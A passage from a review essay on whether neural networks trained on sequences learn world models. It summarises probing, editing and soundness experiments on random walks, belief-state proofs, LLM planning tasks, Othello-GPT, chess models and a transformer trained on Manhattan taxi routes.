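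If the walker is back at the start, all four moves have a probability of 1/4, whether it has taken two steps or six. If it then goes right, the probability that it comes straight back is 0.280 in the first case and 0.290 in the second, because in the second it has fewer steps left to wander. So when the walker is at the start, the time matters for predicting the step after next, though not the next step.

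Obstacles block both sides of the starting square and of the squares two steps to its left and right, so from any of these three squares the walker can only go up or down, with equal probability. The prediction for the next step is therefore the same at all three, but the predictions for later steps differ because only one of the squares is the endpoint.

The researchers trained 36 one- and two-layer transformers to the lowest possible loss. Immediately after the first attention block, the activations encoded position and time as three numbers, x/t, y/t and log t, where t is the number of steps taken. Linear probes could read these numbers off the activations. When the researchers instead predicted the activations from the three numbers, they explained 86% to 99% of the variation, after averaging over different paths to the same position at the same time. This code therefore makes up most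 of what the activations contain at that stage, and it distinguishes the three squares between obstacles.

The mechanism is simple. The attention block gives nearly equal weight to every move so far. Left and right contribute opposite vectors, as do up and down, so their average is the walker's displacement divided by the number of moves:

(1/t) · Σᵢ Δᵢ = (x, y)/t

The moves right, right, up, left give (1, 1)/4 in any order. A second contribution gives the time and depends only on where each move comes in the sequence.

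Networks trained on different versions of the walk ended up with almost the same code. Right after attention, they scored 0.95 to 0.97 on a similarity measure that equals 1 when two networks arrange the same states identically. Networks trained on the same version scored about as high. One-layer networks trained on the obstacles differed more, but their scores were still at least 0.72. The feedforward block that follows attention turned the shared code into predictions for each network's version of the walk. After this block, the similarity between networks trained on the first version and one-layer networks trained on the obstacles fell from 0.82 to 0.43, and position and time became harder to read with a linear probe.

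The researchers also trained 60 recurrent networks. Except for the smallest ones on the obstacle version, they predicted about as well as the transformers. Probes could also read position and time from the recurrent networks, but those three numbers explained only 48% to 79% of the variation in their activations. The recurrent networks contained the information without a separate stage devoted to it. Two networks can therefore predict about equally well and track the same world even though only one contains a recognisable map of it.

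The need to make later predictions can't explain why the one-layer transformers kept the walker's position. In a transformer with a single layer, later positions attend to the original tokens and never to the result of attention at an earlier position, so each position code serves only one prediction. A better explanation, which the study itself gives, is that averaging the moves takes little computation and provides what the next step needs. The average happens to distinguish the three squares between obstacles, and merging them would take further computation. One objection to the abstraction view's last step is that a network may keep a useless distinction because removing it is more complicated, and this result supports that objection.

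The walk can't be used to distinguish recovery from abstraction, however. Position and time are both the full state of this world and the least that a predictor of the whole future needs, so the network should learn the same code under either view. The study is evidence against the idea that a network trained on moves would learn only which moves tend to follow which. It didn't test whether the position code would remain if the kind of walk changed.

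### What next-token training does not guarantee

Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Belief State Transformer* that a perfect next-token predictor need not form a belief state in the vector from which it computes its output. Their proof uses a world with only two texts, ACA and BCB, which are equally likely. The second letter is always C, so a network can produce the same output vector after A as after B. To predict the third letter, it looks back at the first and copies it. Its loss is as low as possible, 1 bit for the first letter and 0 for the others, although its vector after the first letter didn't record which letter that was, the only information needed to predict the third.

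Requiring the network to predict several tokens ahead doesn't rule this out either. Hu and colleagues give the example of the texts DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA, where D means that the next two letters are the same and S means that they differ. After either D or S, the second and third letters are each equally likely to be A or B. A network that predicts each letter separately can therefore represent D and S identically, and lose the information about whether the two letters match.

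These proofs show that such networks can exist, and they concern only the output vector. In the first example, the missing letter is still available at an earlier position, so the proof is compatible with what Shai and colleagues found in their second process, where the final layer lacked the belief state but the layers together contained it. The proof does show that a transformer can predict perfectly without ever forming a single, up-to-date summary of the world, because it can retrieve information from earlier in the text.

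Training can also fail to find information that the next token requires. Hu and colleagues tested transformers on graphs in which several arms radiate from a centre. The network received a list of connections and a goal at the end of one arm, and had to write the path to the goal. Ordinary transformers learned to follow an arm once they were on it but chose the arm at random, so with five arms they succeeded at most one time in five. Hu and colleagues proved that once a network has perfected this shortcut, learning the right first step is at least as hard as learning to tell whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s, a task that is notoriously hard to learn by gradient descent. Their design, which during training also reads the text backwards and predicts earlier tokens, solved all the graphs they tried.

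Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, propose a simpler remedy. The network learns both to predict the next token and to make its next output vector predictable from the current vector and that token. They prove that a network that does both perfectly must have a belief state. In the two-text world, for example, if A and B had the same vector, adding C to each would give the same prediction for the following vector. But the vectors after AC and BC must differ because the next letters differ, so A and B need different vectors too.

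Teoh and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on taxi routes through Manhattan. Both networks always chose a legal turn on routes like those in training, but they differed in how well they tracked their location. When two routes had reached the same corner and had the same destination, the ordinary network continued them identically in 65% of cases, compared with 71% for the network trained with the extra task. With random detours, 85% of the ordinary network's routes were valid, compared with 95% of the other network's.

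The benefit was much smaller on ordinary text. In models with 1.3 billion parameters, the average score on standard tests rose from 58.8% to 59.2%, and next-token prediction became slightly worse on text like the training text. Either models of this size already keep most of the information these tests require, or the tests don't depend much on a compact summary.

A hidden state can also contain a component that the output ignores. Hong proved that this can happen even in a perfect next-token predictor, and that the error in that component can grow in proportion to the number of steps if the network runs on its own hidden states without reading new text. Perfect next-token prediction therefore doesn't guarantee that a network has a sound rule for how the world changes.

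### What language models keep when they plan

Most of these experiments used networks trained only on data from one artificial process. *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (Li, Cao and Cheung, 2024) used a planning task called REPLACE to study models pretrained on ordinary text. The prompt describes a row of containers, the objects in each and a target arrangement. The model must write a series of actions, such as walking left or picking up a letter, that produces the target arrangement.

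They worked out four descriptions of this world, from the complete state to the bare minimum needed to choose the next action. The "world dynamics" description drops only details such as the containers' names, which no action changes, and is enough to predict the result of any action. The "action values" description can't do that, but it preserves how much each action would help or cost in the long run. For each description, they trained probes on the activations from which the model predicts its next action. A recovery rate of 0 is no better than guessing from the frequency of each answer, and 100 is perfect. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, after further training on the task, the average rates were:

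| Description of the world | Recovery rate |
| --- | --- |
| Complete state | 28.5 |
| World dynamics | 30.6 |
| Action values | 73.0 |
| Best next action | 87.8 |

The probes recovered the agent's location at a rate of 99 and the objects within its reach at 94, but the locations of all the objects at only 8. Roughly as the abstraction view predicts, the model kept more than it needed for its next action, including much of what determined the long-term value of its options, but very little else about the world.

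A variation on the task strengthens that interpretation. The objects' colours were originally irrelevant, and probes on Llama 2 found no information about them. When Li, Cao and Cheung trained the model on a version in which the agent sometimes had to repaint objects a different colour, it gained little more than the distinction the new task needed. Probes could partly recover which colours a nearby object did not have, at a rate of 38, but they still couldn't recover its actual colour.

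However, the network still held the missing information elsewhere. When the researchers probed Llama 2's activations at the words for the objects instead, they recovered the objects' locations at a rate of about 96. This is partly unsurprising, since the prompt states where the objects start, but it means that the model could look up a location when it needed one, much as the network in the two-text world could look up the first letter. The abstraction that Li, Cao and Cheung found is in the part of the network that chooses the next action, and the model as a whole kept more information.

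The models also kept some useless information. Phi-3, a larger model, kept the containers' names at a rate of about 40 without any training on the task, although the names affect neither the plan nor the results of actions. It solved only 19% of the problems, so its activations may reflect a poor plan as much as a general preference for detail. The clearest results came from models trained further on correct solutions, which rewards a focus on the goal more directly than pretraining does. The researchers also didn't intervene on the activations.

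Li, Cao and Cheung also warn against running such tests in a world where what a model needs for its task nearly determines the full state. In such a world, a probe that finds the state can't show that the model represents more than its task requires. Their example is the board game Othello, where the list of legal moves reveals most of the board.

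## Whether models trained on board games represent the board

Othello is a good test of the sceptical view that a network trained on sequences learns only which tokens tend to follow which, although it can't show whether a network keeps more information than it needs for prediction.

### Othello as a list of moves

Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. For example, if black opens on C5, the white disc on D5 is trapped between C5 and a black disc on E5, so it turns black. If white replies on C6, the disc on D5 is trapped diagonally between two white discs and turns white again. The record of this game is just "C5, C6", with no entry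 for D5, although the disc there has changed colour twice and its colour affects which moves are now legal.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on the move records of Othello games. It had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, and its training data included no boards, disc colours or rules. Othello makes a clean test because a short program can calculate the exact board after any list of moves, and there are far too many possible games to memorise. They trained one version on about 140,000 games by human players and another on 20 million games of random legal moves.

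The network trained on random games chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the one trained on human games and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check for memorisation, the researchers trained another network on random games that never opened on C5, which left out a quarter of all possible games. This network still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, only a little better than the error of about 27% for an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer were wrong on as few as 1.7%. The same kind of probe was wrong on about 26% of squares when applied to an untrained network, so the extra layer was not computing the board on its own.

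To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe's output showed a board with one disc changed. They then counted how many moves the network predicted that were illegal on the new board, and how many legal ones it missed. Over 1,000 cases, it averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could reach the new board, it averaged 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. This result is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the sceptical view, because a network that had learned only which moves usually follow which would have no basis for predicting legal moves on an unreachable board.

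### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes had failed because the researchers labelled each disc by colour. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) instead labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and the accuracy of linear probes on the same network rose from 75% to 99.6%. "Mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, so a probe for colour has to reverse its reading every other move, which a probe with an extra layer can do but a linear probe can't.

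The new labels also made editing easier. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding a single vector at each layer, instead of adjusting the activations step by step. This left 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the edit.

A later check strengthens the case for these labels. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes with a simple baseline that assumes discs never change colour. The linear probe for black and white was less accurate than this baseline, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks captures. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" was 98.6% accurate, which closed 92% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy.

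Labelling the discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white doesn't make the network's model less accurate. An accurate model has to distinguish different positions, but it doesn't have to describe them in our terms. As long as nobody has passed, you can tell whose turn it is from the number of discs, and so work out which discs are black. The record of moves doesn't show the colours either, since two players who swapped their sets of discs would produce the same list of moves.

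Passing creates an exception, because a player with no legal move has to pass, so the same number of discs can be on the board with either player to move. If black is to move in one position, reversing the colour of every disc and making it white's turn gives a second position with the same legal moves for the rest of the game. The two positions are therefore equivalent for prediction, and a network that recorded only "mine" and "yours" would represent them identically. The abstraction view allows this, while the recovery view implies that a good enough network would distinguish them, so such pairs would test the two views better than most Othello positions do.

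The endgame offers some evidence for abstraction. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which a probe read all 64 squares correctly with the earliest layer at which the network had the right legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the moves were often right at an earlier layer than the board, and sometimes the probe didn't read the whole board correctly at any layer. By then many discs can no longer affect any remaining move, so tracking them is less useful for predicting legal moves. But a crowded board may also just be harder to compute, and Nanda and colleagues leave both explanations open. The network still used its board representation late in the game, since editing it after move 30 left only 0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 without the edits.

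### A board built from local rules

A person following a game of Othello updates the board after each move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer can't do this for a whole game, because it would need about as many layers as moves. Othello-GPT has eight layers for up to 60 moves, so it has to work out the current board from the list of moves in a few steps, mostly in parallel.

Empty squares are easy to find. Attention heads in the first layer collect the squares already played, and a probe can then tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. Working out who owns each disc is harder, because ownership depends on every capture so far.

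In 2024, researchers who studied the network's individual neurons concluded that it probably tracks the board state with a "bag of heuristics", many independent rules that each cover a small part of the board. For example, if a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, one neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to that player. This is often right, because the move may well have trapped B4 and C4 against a disc on D4. But the move may instead have trapped discs along a different line, and later layers then have to correct the mistake. The rule applies only to these squares, so other neurons have to handle the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

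Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search for rule-based neurons in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts the neuron's activity from a series of up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In the sixth of the model's eight layers, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons detect a pattern of discs that makes a particular move legal, so they use the model's representation of the board rather than build it.

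To check that the rules matter, Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons for one pattern. For squares outside the centre, the probability of a move that this pattern made legal fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% when a different pattern made the same move legal. The effect is quite specific but far from complete, so the network must have other ways to find the move. More than half of the neurons in that layer didn't fit a short rule, and Singh and colleagues cite work on circuits that carry changes of ownership from move to move, which aren't rules of this kind. "Bag of heuristics" therefore describes part of the network well.

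A board that comes from such rules can still be a world model, because what matters is whether the results are right, not how the network computes them. An ordinary program for finding legal moves loops over the squares and checks each line. Anyone who watched the processor without seeing the source code would see only hundreds of local checks. A network that does all its checks at once will look even more like a collection of tricks.

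But a world model also has to represent how states change, and here the patchwork is a weakness. Othello's capture rule is the same everywhere on the board. A network that learns it separately for each group of squares can be right in one corner and wrong in another, depending on what the training games covered. The edits to impossible boards can't rule this out, because they give the network a ready-made board and test only what it does next. Othello-GPT's representation of positions in ordinary games is almost fully accurate, but the evidence that it has learned the capture rule is much weaker. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), a philosophical account that uses Othello as a case study, describes the network as having an internal model of both the board and the rules, which is more than these experiments show.

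### Other networks

Later work tested whether the result depends on one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, to play Othello. After training on all the random games, every model chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to 2.8–6.2%. With human games, the error rate was 3–14% for one move and 22–37% for two. Earlier training on ordinary text usually made the models worse at Othello.

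Yuan and Søgaard also looked for a linear map that would line up one model's activations with another's, and found similarities of 69% to 97%. They regard this as stronger evidence for a world model than earlier probes gave.

Similarity between networks is probably weaker evidence that they represent the board. The comparison used models trained on only 20,000 games, which still made many mistakes. On random games, two of them, Bart and Mistral, reached a similarity of 97% although they chose illegal moves 32% and 34% of the time, so networks can evidently be this similar without representing the board reliably. Two networks that read the same moves could also match because both store the moves. As with the Platonic hypothesis, similarity between two networks doesn't show that either represents the world accurately.

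### Two games in one network

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained each network on a mixture of two games. The same list of moves can lead to a different board in each game, so this setup tests more directly which distinctions a network keeps.

In one mixture, the second game had the same rules as Othello but used new, randomly assigned tokens for the squares. The network's codes for the two boards looked unrelated before rotation, with a similarity of 0.03. After rotation, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random codes put through the same process. The network had therefore learned the structure of the game separately from the names of the squares, which a table of common token sequences would not do.

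In another mixture, the second game changed the capture rule so that only the two outermost discs in a trapped line changed colour. Many move sequences are legal in both games, and a good predictor then has to account for both boards. The network used largely the same code for both. In the last layer, the codes for a square differed roughly in proportion to how often the square's state differed between the two games. Chawla and colleagues also found a small circuit in the middle layers that tracks which game is in progress. Moves legal only in ordinary Othello initially received 48% of the probability that the network gave to moves legal in just one of the games. Steering the circuit could raise this share to 68% or lower it to 1%.

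The third mixture produced the most interesting result for the abstraction view. Its second game had a different starting position and looser rules about where players could move, and trapped discs left the board. Almost every such game soon includes a move that would be illegal in Othello. Out of 20 million games, Chawla and colleagues expected about 19,500 to be compatible with Othello after five moves and only about 19 after ten. The network could therefore treat a list of moves that was legal in both games as ordinary Othello. Probes on such lists recovered the Othello board with 99% accuracy but the other game's board with only 67%.

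So the network maintained a second board when training often rewarded it, but that board degraded when training almost never did. Dalla Riva's penalty formula predicts this for rare distinctions, and here the evidence comes from a trained network rather than a calculation from word statistics. But the network may never have learned to handle the rare cases, because training included hardly any examples of them, so the result doesn't show that the second board was lost to save space. Steering an early layer towards the second game raised the accuracy for its board to 77%, so the network still had some of the ability.

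### Do different routes to a board lead to the same answer?

Players can often reach the same board by different sequences of moves. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) adapts a kind of test first applied to taxi routes, which checks whether a network treats such sequences alike. The researchers randomly labelled each board 0 or 1, trained the network a little further on a few labelled sequences, and checked which labels it predicted for new ones. If the network represents the board, it should predict the same label for any two sequences that lead to the same board, however the labels were assigned.

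Training on Othello did not improve the transformer's score on either of two measures, where 1 is perfect. For giving the same board the same label, it scored 0.70, compared with 0.71 for a transformer with no training on the game. For treating different boards differently, it scored 0.62, compared with 0.84 for the untrained one. Networks trained to write out the board often produced wrong boards that still allowed the right legal moves. This suggests that the networks group boards by their legal next moves, which is a coarser abstraction than the board itself.

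This result can be consistent with the probe results, because a probe tests whether information is present anywhere in the activations, whereas the labelling test measures which features a network picks up most easily when it learns something new. A network can contain an accurate board without relying on it for an arbitrary new task. The networks were also weaker than the original Othello-GPT, and their top choice was a legal move only about 90% of the time.

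### Causes in the attention pattern

Rohekar and colleagues looked for a graph of which moves made later moves possible, rather than for the board. In one of their examples, black's first move turns a disc black, and black's next move uses that disc to trap another. The graph should therefore have an arrow to black's second move from its first, but not from the white move in between, which played no part in it.

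They start from a linear causal model, X = GX + U. The entry G(i, j) is the direct effect of move j on move i, and U stands for everything else. Solving for X gives:

X = (I − G)⁻¹U = (I + G + G² + …)U

The powers of G add up the effects that pass through one or more intermediate moves. Attention also describes how much each position draws on earlier ones, so Rohekar and colleagues propose that the last layer's attention matrix, after rescaling, corresponds to (I − G)⁻¹. They then test which pairs of moves remain related when other moves are held fixed, and remove the links between pairs that do not. For each list of moves, they build one graph per attention head.

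They applied this to the version of Othello-GPT trained on human games, using 1,000 games of random legal moves. The network predicted a legal move 95% of the time overall, but only 88% after 15 moves. They also scored how clearly the attention pattern separated related moves from unrelated ones. For games of 15 to 22 moves, this score was significantly higher when the network went on to predict a legal move. Switching off the lowest-scoring attention heads did less damage than switching off the highest-scoring ones.

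This is suggestive, but it doesn't establish that the network uses a causal model. The score may only reflect how orderly the attention pattern is, and attention is likely to be more orderly on positions the network handles well. The method also assumes that attention weights measure influence and that the influences are linear. Rohekar and colleagues accept that attention by itself contains only associations, the lowest level of Pearl's hierarchy, though one can infer causes from these under certain assumptions. The drop to 88% is easier to interpret. Random games follow the same rules as human games but reach unfamiliar positions, and a network that had fully learned the rules would do equally well on both.

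### Chess and the search for illegal moves

Experiments with chess, which has more complicated rules than Othello, have produced similar results. In 2024 Adam Karvonen trained networks on chess games and used linear probes to read the board from their activations. The networks also learned to estimate the players' skill, which makes sense because the players are part of the process that produces the moves. But a network can score well on typical games without having learned the rules completely.

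Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, searched for such gaps. They call a network sound if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence that doesn't end the game:

m(s) ∈ W(s) for every legal sequence s with W(s) ≠ ∅

Here W(s) is the set of legal next moves and m(s) is the network's choice. A sound network doesn't have to be able to produce every legal game. Balogh and Jelasity chose this weaker standard because, even for fairly simple languages, no method can guarantee learning exactly which sequences are legal from examples alone.

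Soundness is also weaker than having a veridical model, because a network could represent two different positions as the same and remain sound if it chose a move that was legal in both. A single illegal move proves that a network is unsound, but not that it has no representation of the board.

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 networks, using six collections of games and four training methods. The ones with the most data chose legal moves at least 99.75% of the time on ordinary test games. Each network then played black against an adversary. The adversary made only legal moves, but always picked the one after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. They repeated this from 1,000 openings and compared the results with those of an opponent who moved at random. For networks trained only to predict the next token, the share of games in which the network made an illegal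 move was:

| Training games | Opening | Random opponent | Adversary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500,000 random | from training games | 95% | 99.6% |
| 10 million random | from training games | 67% | 97% |
| 16 million human | from training games | 11% | 38–39% |
| 16 million human | 20 random moves | 24% | 67% |
| 16 million human | 60 random moves | 50% | 86% |

None of the networks was sound, although more data helped. The network trained on human games looked much safer than the others until Balogh and Jelasity gave it random openings. They suggest that it had learned to predict good moves as well as legal ones, so it concentrated on a few strong moves, which kept the game close to positions in its training data. This may not be the whole explanation, because even after 60 random moves the network still did better than the one trained on 10 million random games.

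Some networks also became very unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the longest in their training data. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the networks don't use an abstract board, since the rules of chess are the same however long the game has lasted. A simpler explanation is that the GPT-2 design they used has a separate learned vector for each place in the sequence, and the vectors for places beyond the longest training game were never trained, so even a network that represented the board perfectly might fail there.

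The study's evidence on probes challenges the Othello results more. When the adversary instead tried to make the probe misread the board, it was much less successful at producing illegal moves. For the network trained on 10 million random games, 86% of the illegal moves that did occur were also illegal on the board the probe read from the network's activations. Training the network to report the board alongside its next move made almost no difference to soundness. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board has little causal influence on the choice of move.

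But they read the board from the last layer, where the network has nearly finished choosing its move. The network could have used the board in earlier layers and carried a copy to the end that had no further effect. In Othello-GPT, edits had to begin in the middle layers to work well. Similar edits seem to work in chess. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), a study of networks trained on poker, cites an experiment by Mei and colleagues in which editing a chess network's features for pieces and squares changed its moves in predictable ways.

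## Whether a model of taxi routes has learned the street map

A network that makes an illegal move in chess may represent the board incorrectly, or it may represent the board correctly but fail to use that representation. Two teams reached opposite conclusions about whether a network trained on taxi routes through Manhattan had learned the street map. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, concluded from the network's output that it was very far from having recovered the map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same network's activations and found a nearly complete map.

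### Routes as lists of turns

Vafa and colleagues started from a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence consists of a starting intersection, a destination, the turns between them written as compass directions such as "N" or "SW", and an end token. It doesn't include the intersections along the way.

They made three collections of routes. The first contained the shortest route for each of 2.9 million real taxi trips. The second contained 31 million shortest routes calculated after adding random, traffic-like delays to the streets. The third contained 91 million random walks, in which the taxi turns at random and the "destination" is just where it stops. They trained a transformer on each collection. Both teams studied the transformer trained on random walks, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters.

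All three networks did very well by the usual measures. The turn they gave the highest probability was legal almost 100% of the time. Given a starting point and destination that were not paired in the training data, they produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time, and 97% of the shortest-path network's routes were the shortest. A linear probe also identified the taxi's current intersection from the activations with 91% to 99% accuracy.

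### Two tests of coherence

Legal moves can be weak evidence of a world model, as Vafa and colleagues show with a simplified version of Connect 4. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is legal if its column has space. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions, even though it has no information about the board.

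Their alternative comes from the theory of finite automata, systems with a finite number of states and a fixed rule for which state each token leads to. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, implies that in the smallest automaton for a set of legal sequences, two histories lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are legal after both. Vafa and colleagues turned each direction of this equivalence into a test.

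Suppose the game has only two columns, left and right, with room for three discs each. The histories "left, right" and "right, left" lead to the same board, so a network passes the compression test for this pair if it allows the same continuations after both.

The histories "left, right" and "left, left" lead to different boards. The next disc can go in either column on both boards, so looking one move ahead isn't enough to tell them apart. But "left, left" is a legal continuation of the first history and not of the second, which leaves only one space in the left column. Five longer continuations, such as "right, left, left", also become illegal after the second history only at their last move. In the distinction test, recall is the share of these six continuations that the network allows after the first history but not the second. Precision is the share of the continuations the network separates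 in this way that are in fact legal after the first history but not the second. The random program allows every continuation after every history, so it gets a perfect score on the compression test but has a recall of 0.

A real network gives every token some probability, so Vafa and colleagues counted a continuation as allowed if each of its tokens had a probability above 1%. For the compression test, they took two routes that had reached the same intersection with the same destination, sampled 30 continuations after one, and checked whether the network allowed all of them after the other. The average scores were:

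| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with delays | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk network almost always told different states apart, but half the time it also treated the same state differently depending on the route the taxi had taken to it.

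A network trained only on next tokens can pass both tests. Vafa and colleagues also tested the original Othello-GPT networks, and the one trained on random games scored at least 0.98 on every measure. The one trained on human games scored 0.00 for compression. They also tested general language models on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4, now an old model, solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the answer but scored 0.21 for compression. Its score was low because, when given two equivalent sets of clues, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible.

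### The reconstructed map

Vafa and colleagues then drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. They picked 6,400 pairs of intersections at random and had the network write a route for each. An algorithm traced the routes, using real streets where it could and adding a street where a route required one. Some streets on the resulting map ran in a different direction from their label, and others would have needed flyovers. As a control, they took correct routes and introduced random errors into the same share of them as the network had got wrong. The algorithm drew a much cleaner map from these routes.

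They also forced the taxi to take detours. When they replaced three quarters of the random-walk network's turns with random legal ones, 74% of its routes were valid. When they instead used the legal turn to which the network assigned the lowest probability, 51% were valid. Detours harmed the shortest-path network far more. Replacing 1% of its turns reduced its share of valid routes from 99% to about two thirds, and replacing half reduced it to zero.

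MIT gave the public a simple version of these results in *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), which reported that a model could give near-perfect directions "without having formed an accurate internal map of the city".

### Inside the random-walk network

Beckmann and colleagues looked for the map directly. They averaged the network's activations over many visits to each intersection and subtracted the overall average, which gave them one vector, or code, for each intersection. On new rides, the code closest to the layer 18 activations identified the taxi's intersection 99.7% of the time. This alone adds little, since Vafa and colleagues' probe was 99% accurate on this network. The important new evidence concerns whether the network uses these codes and whether it also represents the streets.

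To test whether the network uses its codes for intersections, Beckmann and colleagues "teleported" the taxi. They chose two intersections, X and T, that were each one move from the same destination but required different moves to reach it. With the taxi at X, they subtracted the code for X from the activations in layer 11 and added the code for T. In 200 such cases, the network chose the right move from T 93% of the time. It never chose that move without the edit, and chose it 8% of the time when the edit used the codes of random intersections. In a larger test of 4,202 intersections, the edit worked more than half the time for 94% of the intersections.

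They tested the streets in two ways. In the first test, they inserted the code for an intersection, gave the network a move, and checked which intersection's code grew the most. That intersection was the correct next one for 76.6% of 8,934 streets. In the second, they trained a linear probe for each compass direction to predict which intersection a move in that direction would lead to. The probes were right 89.2% of the time at intersections left out of their training.

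Neither result is conclusive alone. The codes also carry latitude and longitude, so a probe may partly have learned to use these to pick, for example, the intersection one block north, instead of reading off a street that the network represents. The insertion test avoids this problem because it needs no trained probe, but it can be unreliable. As a smaller network was being trained on the same routes, the share of streets for which the right intersection was among the test's top five fell from 59% to 32%, although the probes' accuracy rose from 72% to 83%. Beckmann and colleagues suspect that the insertion test is too artificial, because it gives the network only one earlier position to work from.

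The network uses earlier positions to keep a running estimate of where the taxi is. When Beckmann and colleagues erased the codes for earlier positions in rides of about 30 moves, they could identify the current intersection only 14.8% of the time. Keeping the last six positions raised this to 91.7%. Erasing the codes for the earlier moves instead had little effect. A transformer can predict well without a running estimate, but this network learned something close to one.

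To steer the taxi to its destination, the network needs a direction as well as a map. It represents that direction in what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a pair of dimensions in its activations in which the angle gives the direction of the destination with a median error of 18°. When they set the compass to a direction of their choice, the taxi travelled that way for the next 12 moves, also with a median error of 18°. When they removed it, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but the share of distant destinations that the taxi reached fell from 94% to 23%.

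### Why the taxi gets lost

If the map is so good, something else must explain the illegal turns. Beckmann and colleagues' explanation depends on superposition, the idea that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. According to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), this works because only a small fraction of the features are active at once. The idea comes from Anthropic's experiments on toy networks. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) recounts that these networks learned from data whose true features the researchers already knew.

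Beckmann and colleagues found codes for 4,516 intersections in activations with 1,600 dimensions, and 90% of the variation between the codes lay in 244 dimensions. The average angle between a code and its nearest neighbour is 48°, which has a cosine of about 0.67. So if the network activates the code for the true intersection with a strength of 500, the nearest other code scores about 335, a gap of 165. If the strength falls to 250, the gap halves to about 83, and much less stray activity can make the wrong intersection score higher.

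Vafa and colleagues' map test often creates these conditions. Two random intersections are typically 32 moves apart, whereas training rides typically start 9 moves from their destination. The network's routes also meander because it was trained on random walks. As a result, the taxi is sometimes still far from its destination late in a ride, when the stray activity is greater and the code for its true position is unusually weak. States at least 60 moves into a ride and at least 20 moves from the destination make up 0.1% of ordinary rides and 5.4% of the test, but account for 57% of the illegal moves.

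The network made an illegal move on 8.5% of the test rides. In about a quarter of these failures, a wrong intersection had the strongest code. In another quarter, the correct code was strongest, but other active codes still pushed the network towards an illegal turn. In 29%, the correct code was very weak and the strongest wrong code barely resembled it. Another 16% happened late in rides, when the network was also close to stopping. Clearing the stray activity while leaving the correct code unchanged cut the probability of illegal moves by 63% to 90%, depending on the kind of failure.

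Beckmann and colleagues also tried a repair that lasted the whole ride, in which they added the code for the taxi's true intersection after every move:

| Test | Without repair | With repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rides without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Successful rides with adversarial detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 |

The repair gives the network the taxi's location but adds no streets to its map, so the improvement must come from better use of what the network already has. The repair prevented about two thirds of the failures in the first test, but only a quarter of those with detours and a third of those in the compression test. The remaining failures may have other causes, or the repair may have been too crude. Some detour rides fail because the taxi stops in the wrong place, which isn't evidence of a bad map.

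The networks that Teoh and colleagues trained on taxi routes support this explanation. They are smaller than the original and were trained for six passes over the same random walks instead of one. The network trained only on next tokens has a map no better than the original's by Beckmann and colleagues' measures, but it made illegal moves on only 3.3% of the test rides.

The low compression scores may also reflect the network's trouble with long journeys rather than a bad map, because the test mostly measured how well it handled the journey after two routes had met. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the compression test, and in every pair they found the correct shared intersection in the activations at the end of both routes. When they changed only the destination, the score fell from 0.98 for destinations up to four moves away to 0.17 for those more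 than 60 moves away.

### Similar codes for similar corners

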